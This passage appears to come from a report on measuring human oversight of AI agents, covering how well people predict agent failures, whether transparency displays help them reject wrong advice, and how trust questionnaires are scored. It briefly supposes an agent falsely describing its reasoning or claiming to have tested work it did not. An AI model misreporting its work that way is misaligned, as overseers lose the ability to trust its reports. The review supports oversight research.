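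Nine correct out of 12 may not be much, though. If the right answer was "asks for permission" in eight of the cases, someone who always chose that option would get eight right without looking at the task. Against this baseline, the developer scores (9 − 8) / (12 − 8) = 0.25. Both the raw score and the adjusted score are worth reporting.

People can sometimes predict very complicated systems. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants got no description of the algorithm and had to predict which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did best when they recognised the idea behind the algorithm, could hold that idea as a single concept, and applied it in the same way as the algorithm. When any of these conditions failed, accuracy was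 close to chance. Participants could predict some algorithms based on language models, but not some that only counted words.

People seem to predict what a system will do partly by judging the case themselves, as Schuff and colleagues suspected their participants did. But an overseer most needs to foresee the cases where the agent's judgment differs from their own.

Predictability can also vary within a single task. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) used statistical models instead of people to predict coding agents' next actions at 7,616 points. It was easier to predict which file path an agent would choose than what search query it would write. A single average would have hidden this difference, so tests with people should also report results by type of action.

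### When people understand less than they think

People often think they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, a study of 40 people whom they observed and 107 who took part online. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI system's prediction of the risk of default. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the prediction. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers had examined that understanding.

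The shading probably gave people false confidence because it explained one prediction at a time. Facts about a borrower can interact, so the same fact may strongly affect the prediction for one person and barely affect it for another. Someone who has followed 16 individual explanations may still not know the general rule. Teams can check for this false confidence with little effort by collecting ratings before and after a test.

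*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people notice a defect in AI systems. The systems answered questions about pictures that participants saw in colour, but for half of the items the systems received only a greyscale version. Asked what season a greyscale photograph showed, one system wrongly answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green. Of the 160 participants, 80 saw only answers and 80 also saw explanations. Explanations generally made the systems seem more competent, whether or not they received colour images, although the researchers had expected explanations to expose the problem with colour. However, each participant saw a mixture of systems, which would have made it harder to learn the weaknesses of any one of them.

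Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers. Participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or from 0.23 to 0.27 after correction for guessing.

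| Change in the follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A different quantity, such as "some birds" for "all birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| A reversed premise | 36% | 40% |
| Whatever change GPT-3.5 proposed | 56% | 54% |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, but the gain is small, and participants' second look at the questions could explain some of it. Some participants also abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up. GPT-4 is now an old model, and answering trivia questions is much simpler than working as an agent, so the gap may differ in size for current systems.

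Replacing the participants with a language model would have hidden the gap. When models made the predictions, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one, averaged over a wider set of questions and explanations. On the questions people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

People can also understand a system better without feeling that they do. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites a study in which explanations of a more transparent kind of model improved people's test results but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood it. Scores on the Perceived System Predictability scale are also only weakly linked to correct predictions, which is another reason to collect both self-ratings and test results.

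### Choosing cases that include failures

How predictable GPT-4 seemed depended largely on the choice of questions. With agents, the easiest mistake is to draw test cases at random from ordinary work. If an agent handles 19 tasks in 20 correctly, a person who always predicts success will be right about 95% of the time but foresee none of the agent's failures.

Schuff and colleagues avoided this problem when they chose examples for people to learn from. Of the 20 restaurant reviews, the program classified ten correctly and ten incorrectly, with equal numbers of positive and negative decisions in each group. They also repeated two reviews so that people could see whether the program gave the same answer twice. But people who learn from these examples may expect an agent to fail half the time. It would be better to give them a realistic sense of how often it fails, and save the large share of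 failures for the test.

For the billing agent, a tester could collect past failures, group them by cause and pair each failure with a similar task that the agent completed correctly. The tester might pair a request involving refunds with one involving cancelled charges. The developer, who hasn't seen these tasks, then predicts which ones the agent will fail. Suppose the developer predicts failure for nine of the 12 tasks that failed (75%) and three of the 12 that succeeded (25%). This difference shows that the developer can tell the two groups apart. Someone who merely distrusted the agent would predict failure equally often in both groups.

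If the agent's actions vary from run to run, the tester should repeat each task. When the agent takes the same action in only seven of ten runs, even a person who knows it perfectly can expect to predict its action correctly about 70% of the time.

Someone who can predict an agent's failure may not know what caused it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a test of diagnosis in which 70 people, some with explanations and some without, had to identify what in an agent's surroundings had led it to act wrongly. For the billing agent, a tester could ask a developer which line of the brief to change so that refunds work, then run the agent on the changed brief. Whether people accept or reject faulty work still needs its own measure, because predicting an AI system's behaviour and detecting its errors were distinct tasks in earlier research cited by Popowski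 and colleagues.

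## Experiments with decision aids: does transparency help people catch errors?

Predicting that an agent will fail is useful only if people then reject its faulty work. Researchers have mostly studied this with decision aids, programs that recommend an action and leave the choice to a person. In the standard experiment, participants accept or reject each of a long series of recommendations, some of which are wrong. The researchers vary how much of the aid's reasoning participants see and compare the resulting decisions.

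A decision aid is simpler than an agent because it makes one recommendation and waits for a person to decide. But the Madrid traveller is in much the same position as someone using a decision aid when her agent asks her to approve a payment. The experimenters know which recommendations are wrong, so they can count the errors people catch.

### Scoring people who accept or reject advice

Researchers borrow terms from signal detection theory, which deals with how well people tell a faint signal from noise. In these experiments, the "signal" is the advice being correct.

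| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The person rejects it** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that people accept. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they reject, so it measures how often they catch errors. The false alarm rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they accept, or 1 minus the correct rejection rate. The name is confusing because a "false alarm" here is an error that someone failed to catch.

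Neither rate means much alone. Someone who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate, and someone who rejects everything catches every error. Researchers therefore combine the rates into two further measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, larger proportions become positive and smaller ones negative. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. It is zero if they accept both equally often. Bias, c, measures how inclined they are to accept or reject advice in general, and a negative value means they lean towards accepting it.

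Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right, and people judge them with each of two displays.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 75 | 60 | 69 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.10 | 1.66 |
| Bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.58 |

With low transparency, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253. Sensitivity is therefore 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.10, and bias is −½ (0.842 − 0.253) = −0.29. With high transparency, only the hit rate changes, and z(0.92) is 1.405.

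Sensitivity has improved a good deal, but people catch no more errors than before because they have used their better judgement only to accept more of the right recommendations. With the same d′ of 1.66, they could instead have kept accepting 60 of the right recommendations and let through about five wrong ones rather than ten. A report that "transparency improved the accuracy of decisions" could describe either outcome.

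Leaning towards acceptance isn't necessarily a mistake, since most of the advice is right. In the standard model behind these measures, the bias that minimises the total cost of wrong decisions is:

best c = ln[(share of wrong advice × cost of accepting it) / (share of right advice × cost of rejecting it)] / d′

If both mistakes are equally bad, the best criterion with high transparency is ln(25/75) / 1.66 = −0.66, so people should accept advice slightly more readily than they do. If accepting wrong advice is three times as bad as rejecting right advice, the best criterion is zero, and people accept advice far too readily. Companies often appoint overseers because some errors are expensive, so the correct rejection rate deserves separate attention even when d′ has improved.

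### Two hundred missions with a fallible adviser

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited land, sea or air vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on arrival time, how easily outsiders could discover it, and fuel use. The screen gave each factor a weight, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. Symbols on a map marked conditions such as rain, which changed a vehicle's figures only if they lay on its path.

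A decision aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The advice was right on 75% of missions. The researchers warned the students that the aid was only reasonably reliable and told them after every mission whether the advice and their own decision had been right.

Each student completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The low-transparency display showed how heavily the Recommender had weighted each factor. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender had rated better on each factor, along with bar charts of its calculations. Above the bars, the display listed the conditions the Recommender had taken into account and the amounts it had added or subtracted for them.

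When the advice was wrong, the Recommender had left out a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both. In the high-transparency display, for example, the chart had no rain symbol if the Recommender had left out rain, and it showed the wrong number if the Recommender had miscalculated rain's effect. Students could therefore find the error by comparing the charts with the map. To keep students from rejecting the advice whenever they found a mistake, the researchers also included similar mistakes in a tenth of the missions with right advice, but these mistakes did not change which choice was best.

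| Average result | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 11.67 seconds | 10.68 seconds |

(One table in the paper prints the two hit rates the wrong way round, but the text and a more detailed table agree with the order here. The researchers calculated d′ and c for each student before averaging, so the average rates don't reproduce them exactly.)

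In 100 missions, the average student accepted about four more right recommendations with the high-transparency display, but accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones with either display. The lack of improvement in rejecting wrong recommendations is unlikely to be due to a small sample. Students' correct rejection rates varied by about 20 percentage points around the average, and with 131 students, a real gain of ten points would almost certainly have been visible.

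Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may not examine this kind of information closely enough to check the advice. Students decided about a second faster when there was more to read, which fits this suggestion. The students may have used the charts to confirm the advice instead of looking for faults in it. If the advice overlooked a condition, the error would be particularly easy to miss, because the only sign of it in the chart is a missing symbol.

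The students' greater readiness to agree did not make their decisions worse overall. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best bias at their level of sensitivity would have been around −0.5, and the high-transparency display moved them closer to it. The result is a concern mainly for an overseer whose job is to stop serious errors.

The low-transparency display also hid less than many agents do. Students using it could still see the map, the weights and the vehicles' figures, so they could work out the answer themselves. During practice missions without advice, they chose the better vehicle about 83% of the time. A developer who can't redo a coding agent's work might gain more from seeing its reasoning than these students did.

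### Stating how confident the aid is

A designer might use confidence labels to direct people's attention to the doubtful cases. In the same experiment, 67 of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each piece of advice. The researchers explained that these labels meant 90% and 60% confident. The labels were accurate, since the advice was right on 45 of every 50 high-confidence missions and 30 of every 50 others.

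These students clearly used the confidence labels but did no better overall than the 64 who saw none. When confidence was high, their hit rate was 0.91 and their correct rejection rate was 0.64; when it was lower, the rates were 0.87 and 0.74. The labels made them less suspicious of the confident advice and more suspicious of the rest, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing more of the Recommender's reasoning did not change this pattern.

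An earlier study of pilots deciding how to deal with ice on their aircraft had a better result. McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots who saw the aid's confidence as it changed were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only how reliable the aid was overall. Tatasciore and colleagues point to a difference in the aids. In the pilots' experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it. If the advice were right 60% of the time, always rejecting it would be wrong more often than right.

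### Errors that the overseer has the facts to spot

An early version of the vehicle task produced a more encouraging result. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several kinds of uninhabited vehicle with help from an agent that recommended a first and a second plan. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the first plan was wrong in three of the eight. The percentages come from Bhaskara's review, except those for the basic plan, which are calculated from the gains it reports.

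| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Here people caught more errors as transparency increased, with no rise in response time or workload. Showing people the aid's reasoning accounted for nearly all the improvement in accepting correct advice. Adding information about uncertainty made them much better still at rejecting wrong advice.

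The results may differ from those of the 2024 experiment because the agent was wrong for a different reason. In Mercado and colleagues' task, the agent erred by not allowing for outside information, such as intelligence reports and the commander's intentions. Participants received this information in messages and could compare it with the agent's reasons, which were always based on accurate information. Statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" also helped them see where to look. The students in 2024 had no such help and had to check the Recommender's calculations.

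If this explanation is right, transparency should help the Madrid traveller notice that the agent chose the wrong office, because she knows where the meeting is. It should help her less with a mistake in adding up the fares. But nobody has tested the explanation directly. Each display also had only three wrong recommendations, so a participant's correct rejection rate had to be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

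Adding detail to an explanation can also undo its benefit. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy through a simulated city. When the agent gave a reason for changing the route, such as dense fog, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations than when it gave none. When the display also showed how old the fog report was, they accepted more wrong recommendations than with the reason alone, and the improvement over giving no reason was no longer significant. The report's age was relevant to the decision, but participants had to work out for themselves what an hour-old report implied, and Wright and colleagues thought the detail had created ambiguity.

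### Less checking with the same accuracy

Two studies from 2021 used similar tasks and shared several researchers, but they reached different conclusions. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) gave one group of participants a more transparent decision aid than another. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator if they paid a small financial penalty, and some decisions had more money at stake than others.

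Greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but it led people to use the calculator less and removed the extra time they otherwise spent on high-risk decisions. When more was at stake, people checked more and were more likely to reject wrong advice, but their workload was also higher.

Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit, and it is one if the display lets people verify the advice with less effort. Its value for oversight is more doubtful. The calculator let people check the advice without relying on the aid's own account, and people who stop using it depend more on that account being true. The same change in behaviour could make people less likely to notice when an agent describes its reasoning falsely. The effect of higher stakes is more encouraging, because it suggests that people could catch more of the errors when they had a reason to try.

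The other study, *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, found that transparency did harm. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, it made people more biased towards agreeing, less likely to reject wrong advice, and worse at telling right advice from wrong. This is a more serious failure than in the 2024 experiment, where sensitivity improved and the correct rejection rate stayed the same.

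### Crews in a simulated nuclear control room

An overseer often supervises a system that is already acting, with no recommendation to accept or reject. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) came closer to this situation in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, which reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator.

The first two experiments studied automation of individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and safety interlocks. The transparent version displayed the automation's activity beside the equipment it controlled, and the system also reported its activities aloud. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with this version responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations in the process, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex. In the second experiment, their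 situation awareness also improved when the spoken reports explained why a piece of equipment had failed, but not when the reports mentioned only the failure.

In the third experiment, an automated system took over the plant's procedures and carried out a cold start-up, while the crew monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. Transparency now meant extra displays listing the system's past and current activities, its upcoming actions and any alerts. Crews with these displays had no better situation awareness and met no more of their goals than crews who had to infer what the system was doing from the plant's readings. They also noticed fewer deviations in the plant and verified less of the plant's information.

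Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews couldn't monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant. A long trace in its own window could similarly distract a developer from the code. But the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so we can't tell which change was responsible. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about assuming that the benefits of transparency extend to agents.

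### What people do with the extra information

More recent experiments have examined how people use the information they are shown. In most earlier studies, transparency came with a recommendation, and people may read an explanation differently once they know what it is meant to justify. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separated the two by having every participant work both with and without recommendations. The task was again to select uninhabited vehicles, with no additional information, a medium amount or a high amount. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes wrong.

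Recommendations made people faster and more accurate, but worse at telling whether the system's information was correct. People apparently scrutinised the information more carefully when they had to reach their own conclusions. More information made decisions faster and lowered workload, but it improved accuracy significantly only when people also had a recommendation.

This complicates the advice to let overseers form their own judgement first. Withholding the recommendation seems to make people more alert to bad information, but in this experiment it also made them less accurate. The experiment did not test showing people the recommendation after they had made a provisional choice.

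People also differ in how much they gain from transparency. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports an experiment with the same kind of task and three levels of transparency. Transparency made the use of advice more accurate among people with more attention control capacity, which is the ability to direct and maintain attention on what matters, but not among those with less. An average gain could therefore come entirely from some of the participants.

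A company could respond by selecting and training overseers accordingly, as the study suggests, or by simplifying the display. It should also test its actual overseers under realistic working conditions, including long shifts.

### Why the reviews disagree

The results vary so much that a summary depends heavily on what it counts. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found a generally favourable trend. With more transparency, people tended to handle both right and wrong proposals better, without a higher workload. Participants responded to proposals in six experiments, supervised a system and could intervene in five, and only watched in the other six. The trend was favourable for responding and supervising but unclear for watching, partly because only one of the watching experiments measured performance.

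The reviewers could not calculate an average effect because the experiments measured different things in different ways, and some reported almost no statistics. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 experiments used non-experts. The review also covered only peer-reviewed articles, so the trend may look better than it is if researchers are less likely to publish experiments in which transparency made no difference.

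Tatasciore and colleagues cite Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, to support the view that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without taking more time or adding to their workload. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. An abstract for a talk on this work, published by TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, adds that designers apply the principle in different ways, which has led to contradictory results even in similar contexts.

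These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because most studies can favour transparency while the average effect remains uncertain. In an invented example, six of ten equally weighted studies find that transparency improves performance by 0.6 standard deviations, and four find that it worsens performance by 0.3. A reviewer who counts results sees more successes than failures. The average is a gain of 0.24, but because the studies differ so much, a 95% confidence interval for the average in similar studies runs from about −0.09 to 0.57. A statistician therefore can't rule out an average of zero, even if transparency really did help in the six successful studies.

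The outcomes also differ. "Task performance" can include speed, target detection and mission completion, while "accurate use of automation" means accepting the automation's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A reviewer who recorded d′ from the 2024 experiment would count it as a success, but one who recorded only correct rejections would report no improvement.

Rajabiyazdi's result therefore means that a designer can't assume a new display will work because transparency has worked elsewhere, though it doesn't show that transparency is useless. Rajabiyazdi also tested a system that helped users decide when machinery needed maintenance, in a separate experiment with 24 people, and found no evidence that showing the reasons for the system's output improved users' reliance on it or made it more effective. An experiment of that size could easily miss a modest benefit, but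 the result is another reason to test each display.

### How an experiment's design can bias its result

The conditions of an experiment also affect how far its result applies to someone overseeing a real agent.

| Design choice | What the experiments did | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Advice was wrong in 25% of missions in 2024 and 37.5% in 2016 | People expect errors, so they probably catch more than they would from an agent that rarely fails |
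| Expertise | Most participants were students or other non-experts | Novices may overlook faults that an expert would recognise from the same display |
| Time pressure | The 2024 experiment allowed 25 seconds for each decision | A display that speeds up a decision has an advantage over one that rewards slow checking |
| Feedback | Students learned after every mission whether the advice was right | People discover how reliable the aid is sooner than most overseers could |
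| Alternatives | The person chose between two plans | Rejecting wrong advice is enough to get the right answer, so nobody has to diagnose or repair anything |
| Cost of checking | Loft and colleagues charged people for using the calculator | People check less, and a display that replaces checking looks more valuable |

Gegoff and colleagues tested the effect of the error rate directly by varying the aid's reliability and telling people beforehand how reliable it was. Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency in this experiment helped people reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable. People may have seen little reason to examine the reasoning of an aid that was usually right. This agrees with Bainbridge's objection to displays for checking a reliable controller.

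In two experiments, Short (2026) found that error type, reliability and transparency all influenced how people used an aid (*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*). A team that seeds only one kind of error in an agent's work may therefore get a result that doesn't hold for the agent's usual failures.

Time pressure could make an explanation less useful, because people have no time to read it, or more useful, because they have no time to do the calculation themselves. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested this with the vehicle task in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Transparency increased sensitivity, but mainly because people accepted correct advice more often, and it again made them more inclined to agree. People doing another task at the same time are also short of time, but the students in the 2024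 study had only one task.

Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies of experts in more realistic settings, including soldiers and navigators, have generally supported transparency. But these experts were often supervising a system or keeping track of a situation, so the results don't directly show how often they would have rejected wrong advice.

The effect of instructions is easy to overlook because they aren't part of the display. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told some participants before a ship-avoidance task which information an imperfect aid used for its recommendations. These participants followed the aid more often and performed better. If an aid is right more often than its user, following it more often can improve performance even if the user catches no more of its errors. The vehicle experiments also trained people to read the displays,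 so an overseer who gets the same display without the training may do worse.

The error rate is the hardest of these conditions to make realistic. Each student in the 2024 experiment judged 50 wrong recommendations in two hours. If an agent makes one error in 50 tasks, a person would have to review 2,500 tasks to see 50 errors. Researchers can instead recruit far more people and give each a long series of tasks with only a few planted errors. The estimate of each person's correct rejection rate would be very imprecise, but the average over everyone could still be informative, and participants would have less reason to expect an error in the next task.

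## Measuring trust and its link to transparency

An overseer's trust in an agent affects how closely they check its work. More trust helps only if the agent deserves it, so raising trust is a poor goal for oversight. Yet designers often hope that a more transparent agent will earn more trust, and in many studies a rise in trust counts as a success.

### When trust is deserved

People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted it too much. They failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little, and lost much of the benefit by rejecting them.

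Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, calls trust warranted when it is caused by the system's ability to do what people expect of it. Trust in a good agent is therefore unwarranted if it comes from liking the agent's logo. Distrust of a poor agent can also be warranted, and a transparency display that produces it has worked. Miller therefore argues that researchers can't interpret a rise in trust unless they know how trustworthy the system was. They have to test the display with better and worse systems.

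Suppose a company tries a new interface on two versions of an agent, and overseers rate their trust from 1 to 5.

| | Old interface | New interface | What better calibration might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the version that is right 90% of the time | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Trust in the version that is right 60% of the time | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Gap | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The new interface has raised trust by half a point for each version. The gap between them is still 0.4, so calibration has not improved. If people act on their trust, they will now accept more of the poor version's mistakes as well as more of the good version's correct work.

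The gap shows only whether people tell the two versions apart. Nobody knows which rating on a five-point scale corresponds to being right 90% of the time, so a company can't tell from a rating of 4.1 whether people trust the agent too much. The company could also ask overseers how many of the next 100 tasks they expect the agent to get right. If they say 85 for the good version and 80 for the poor one, they overestimate the poor one by 20 tasks. This question covers only one of the beliefs behind trust, but the company can compare the answers directly with the agent's record.

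The gap can also shrink simply because the rating scale has a maximum. If people already rate the good version at 4.8, its rating can barely rise, while the poor version's rating can still rise a lot more.

### Twelve statements, two scores

Researchers most often measure trust in AI with a questionnaire from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 2000). People rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system." The other seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system."

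The scale is used more widely than its development justifies. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) found that it met only six of the reviewers' 13 criteria for a well-developed scale. Its developers tested single words and then turned them into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. They also did not define trust.

Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95. Many later researchers have therefore reversed the ratings for the first five statements and averaged all 12 into one trust score. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment to test whether this is justified. They preregistered it, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data.

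The 1,485 participants each watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system behaved well and the other badly. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the bad chatbot gave false answers, such as saying that the sky is brown. After each video, participants filled in the questionnaire, which used "the AI" in place of "the system".

Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, so they were related but not perfect opposites. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers much better than one with a single factor. RMSEA, a measure of misfit, fell from 0.157 to 0.103, still above the recommended limit of 0.06. The other two measures that the researchers relied on moved into the recommended range.

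Scharowski and colleagues recommend the following scoring:

- **Distrust:** the average of statements 1 to 5, without reversing them
- **Trust:** the average of statements 6 to 12
- **Overall score:** none

A single score can hide the difference between someone with little trust or distrust in an agent and someone with more of both. Suppose one developer has barely used the billing agent and averages 2 for both trust and distrust. Another knows it well, trusts it with ordinary charges but is wary of it with refunds, and averages 4 for trust and 4.8 for distrust. The old method gives both a score of 3.67. The first developer needs experience with the agent, while the second may already have a good idea of when to check its work.

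The trust statements are all favourable and the distrust statements are all unfavourable, so the split into two factors may partly reflect how people respond to negative wording. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but answer that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. Positive feelings also correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. There is therefore a good case for reporting two scores, even if it remains open whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

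McGrath, Lack and colleagues also found two factors when they validated the scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). The statement "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to each. But they scored the scale differently, by averaging all 12 statements. They also developed a three-statement version for researchers who need to measure trust repeatedly without interrupting people for long.

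Some of the statements don't suit agents well. Agreeing with "I am familiar with the system" raises the trust score, even for a developer who is familiar with an agent because they have spent months catching its mistakes. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues also found evidence in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. A company should therefore compare scores between agents or displays rather than treat a score above the midpoint as proof that people trust the agent.

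### Asking what kind of trust

A shorter option is a set of six items adapted from Merritt, with statements such as "I trust the Recommender", in which researchers substitute the name of the system they are studying. Another scale by Merritt and colleagues measures a person's general tendency to trust machines, with statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high." Researchers can use it before an experiment to check whether one group is already more trusting. In the first study by McGrath and colleagues, people's tendency to trust machines was related to their trust in AI systems that performed well, but their tendency to trust other people was not.

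The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) asks about reasons for trust. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists its 16 items in four groups:

| Broad type of trust | Group | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent |
| Performance | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous |
| Moral | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic |
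| Moral | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity |

Ullman and Malle (2019) designed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (*MDMT*) for trust between humans and robots, though researchers can also use it for trust between people. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, they tested with 798 participants whether its four subscales could register different gains and losses in trust.

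The moral items are useful for an agent that reports on its own work because they distinguish trust in its sincerity from trust in its capability. A developer may consider the billing agent skilled and still doubt its claim that it tested refunds. A log would let the developer check the claim, while a more capable model might not help.

Whichever scale a team chooses, its questions should be about a specific kind of work. A person may reasonably trust an agent to format invoices but not to handle refunds, and if asked about "the system", they have to average those two levels of trust.

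### What people say and what they do

Questionnaires are a reasonable way to measure trust because trust is an attitude, but people's ratings don't necessarily match their behaviour. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people tended to report more trust in an agent that looked more human. Whether they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

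Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of how eerily human-like agents affect trust. Most of the studies relied on self-reported trust, and most used still images or imaginary scenarios with little live interaction. Someone who rates a picture of an agent has nothing to lose if the agent is wrong. The review doesn't cover transparency, but the same problem arises in studies of transparency.

Miller distinguishes between perceived trust, which people report, and demonstrated trust, which they show by relying on a system. To measure demonstrated trust, an experiment needs a task that people can do well or badly, a penalty for misplaced trust or distrust, and a real choice about whether to rely on the system. The penalty can be small, such as losing a bonus, but researchers may then learn little about decisions with higher stakes. To test whether a display helps people calibrate their trust,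 researchers must also vary how trustworthy the system is.

Miller describes a design from Huber and colleagues that would be easy to adapt for coding agents. A developer works with two versions of an agent without being told which one makes more mistakes. The developer then chooses a version for each of ten new tasks and earns a bonus for every task it completes correctly. The developer must choose before seeing the work or any explanation of it. If a new display helps people calibrate their trust, developers who used it should choose the better version more often than those who did not.

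In another design, each participant works with one version and decides whether to give it the next task or do it themselves. This is closer to many people's jobs, but participants' confidence in their own ability also affects the choice. A developer who can't write the billing function may hand it to an agent they distrust. Scharowski and colleagues also argue that studies that measure only reliance don't really measure trust, since they record behaviour and not an attitude.

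Miller also describes a formula by Schmidt and Biessmann that uses the information shared between two sets of answers, meaning how far one set allows you to predict the other:

T = information shared by the person's and the agent's answers / information shared by the person's and the correct answers

In Miller's account, a score above 1 indicates too much trust, a score below 1 too much distrust, and a score of 1 perfect calibration. This doesn't work for a very good overseer. Suppose every question has two equally likely answers and the agent gets 80% right, with its errors spread evenly. If an overseer accepts all the correct answers and corrects all the errors, their final answers share 1 bit of information per question with the truth but only about 0.28 bits with the agent's answers. This perfect overseer scores 0.28 and would be classed as far too distrustful. The hit rate and the correct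 rejection rate are safer measures because each shows directly which mistakes people make.

### Reliability moved trust, but extra detail did not

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied reliability and transparency in the same experiment. The 193 participants, in four groups, did a version of the uninhabited-vehicle task. The Recommender gave accurate information and the right advice on either 65% or 90% of 120 missions. With medium transparency, participants saw the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle and which vehicle it rated better on each factor. With high transparency, they also saw how it had calculated those scores. Participants rated their trust on the six-item scale at the end.

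| Average result | Reliability: 65% → 90% | Transparency: medium → high |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.30 → 3.14 | No significant difference |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 56.3 → 68.7 | 60.3 → 64.8 |
| Right advice accepted and its information judged correctly | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
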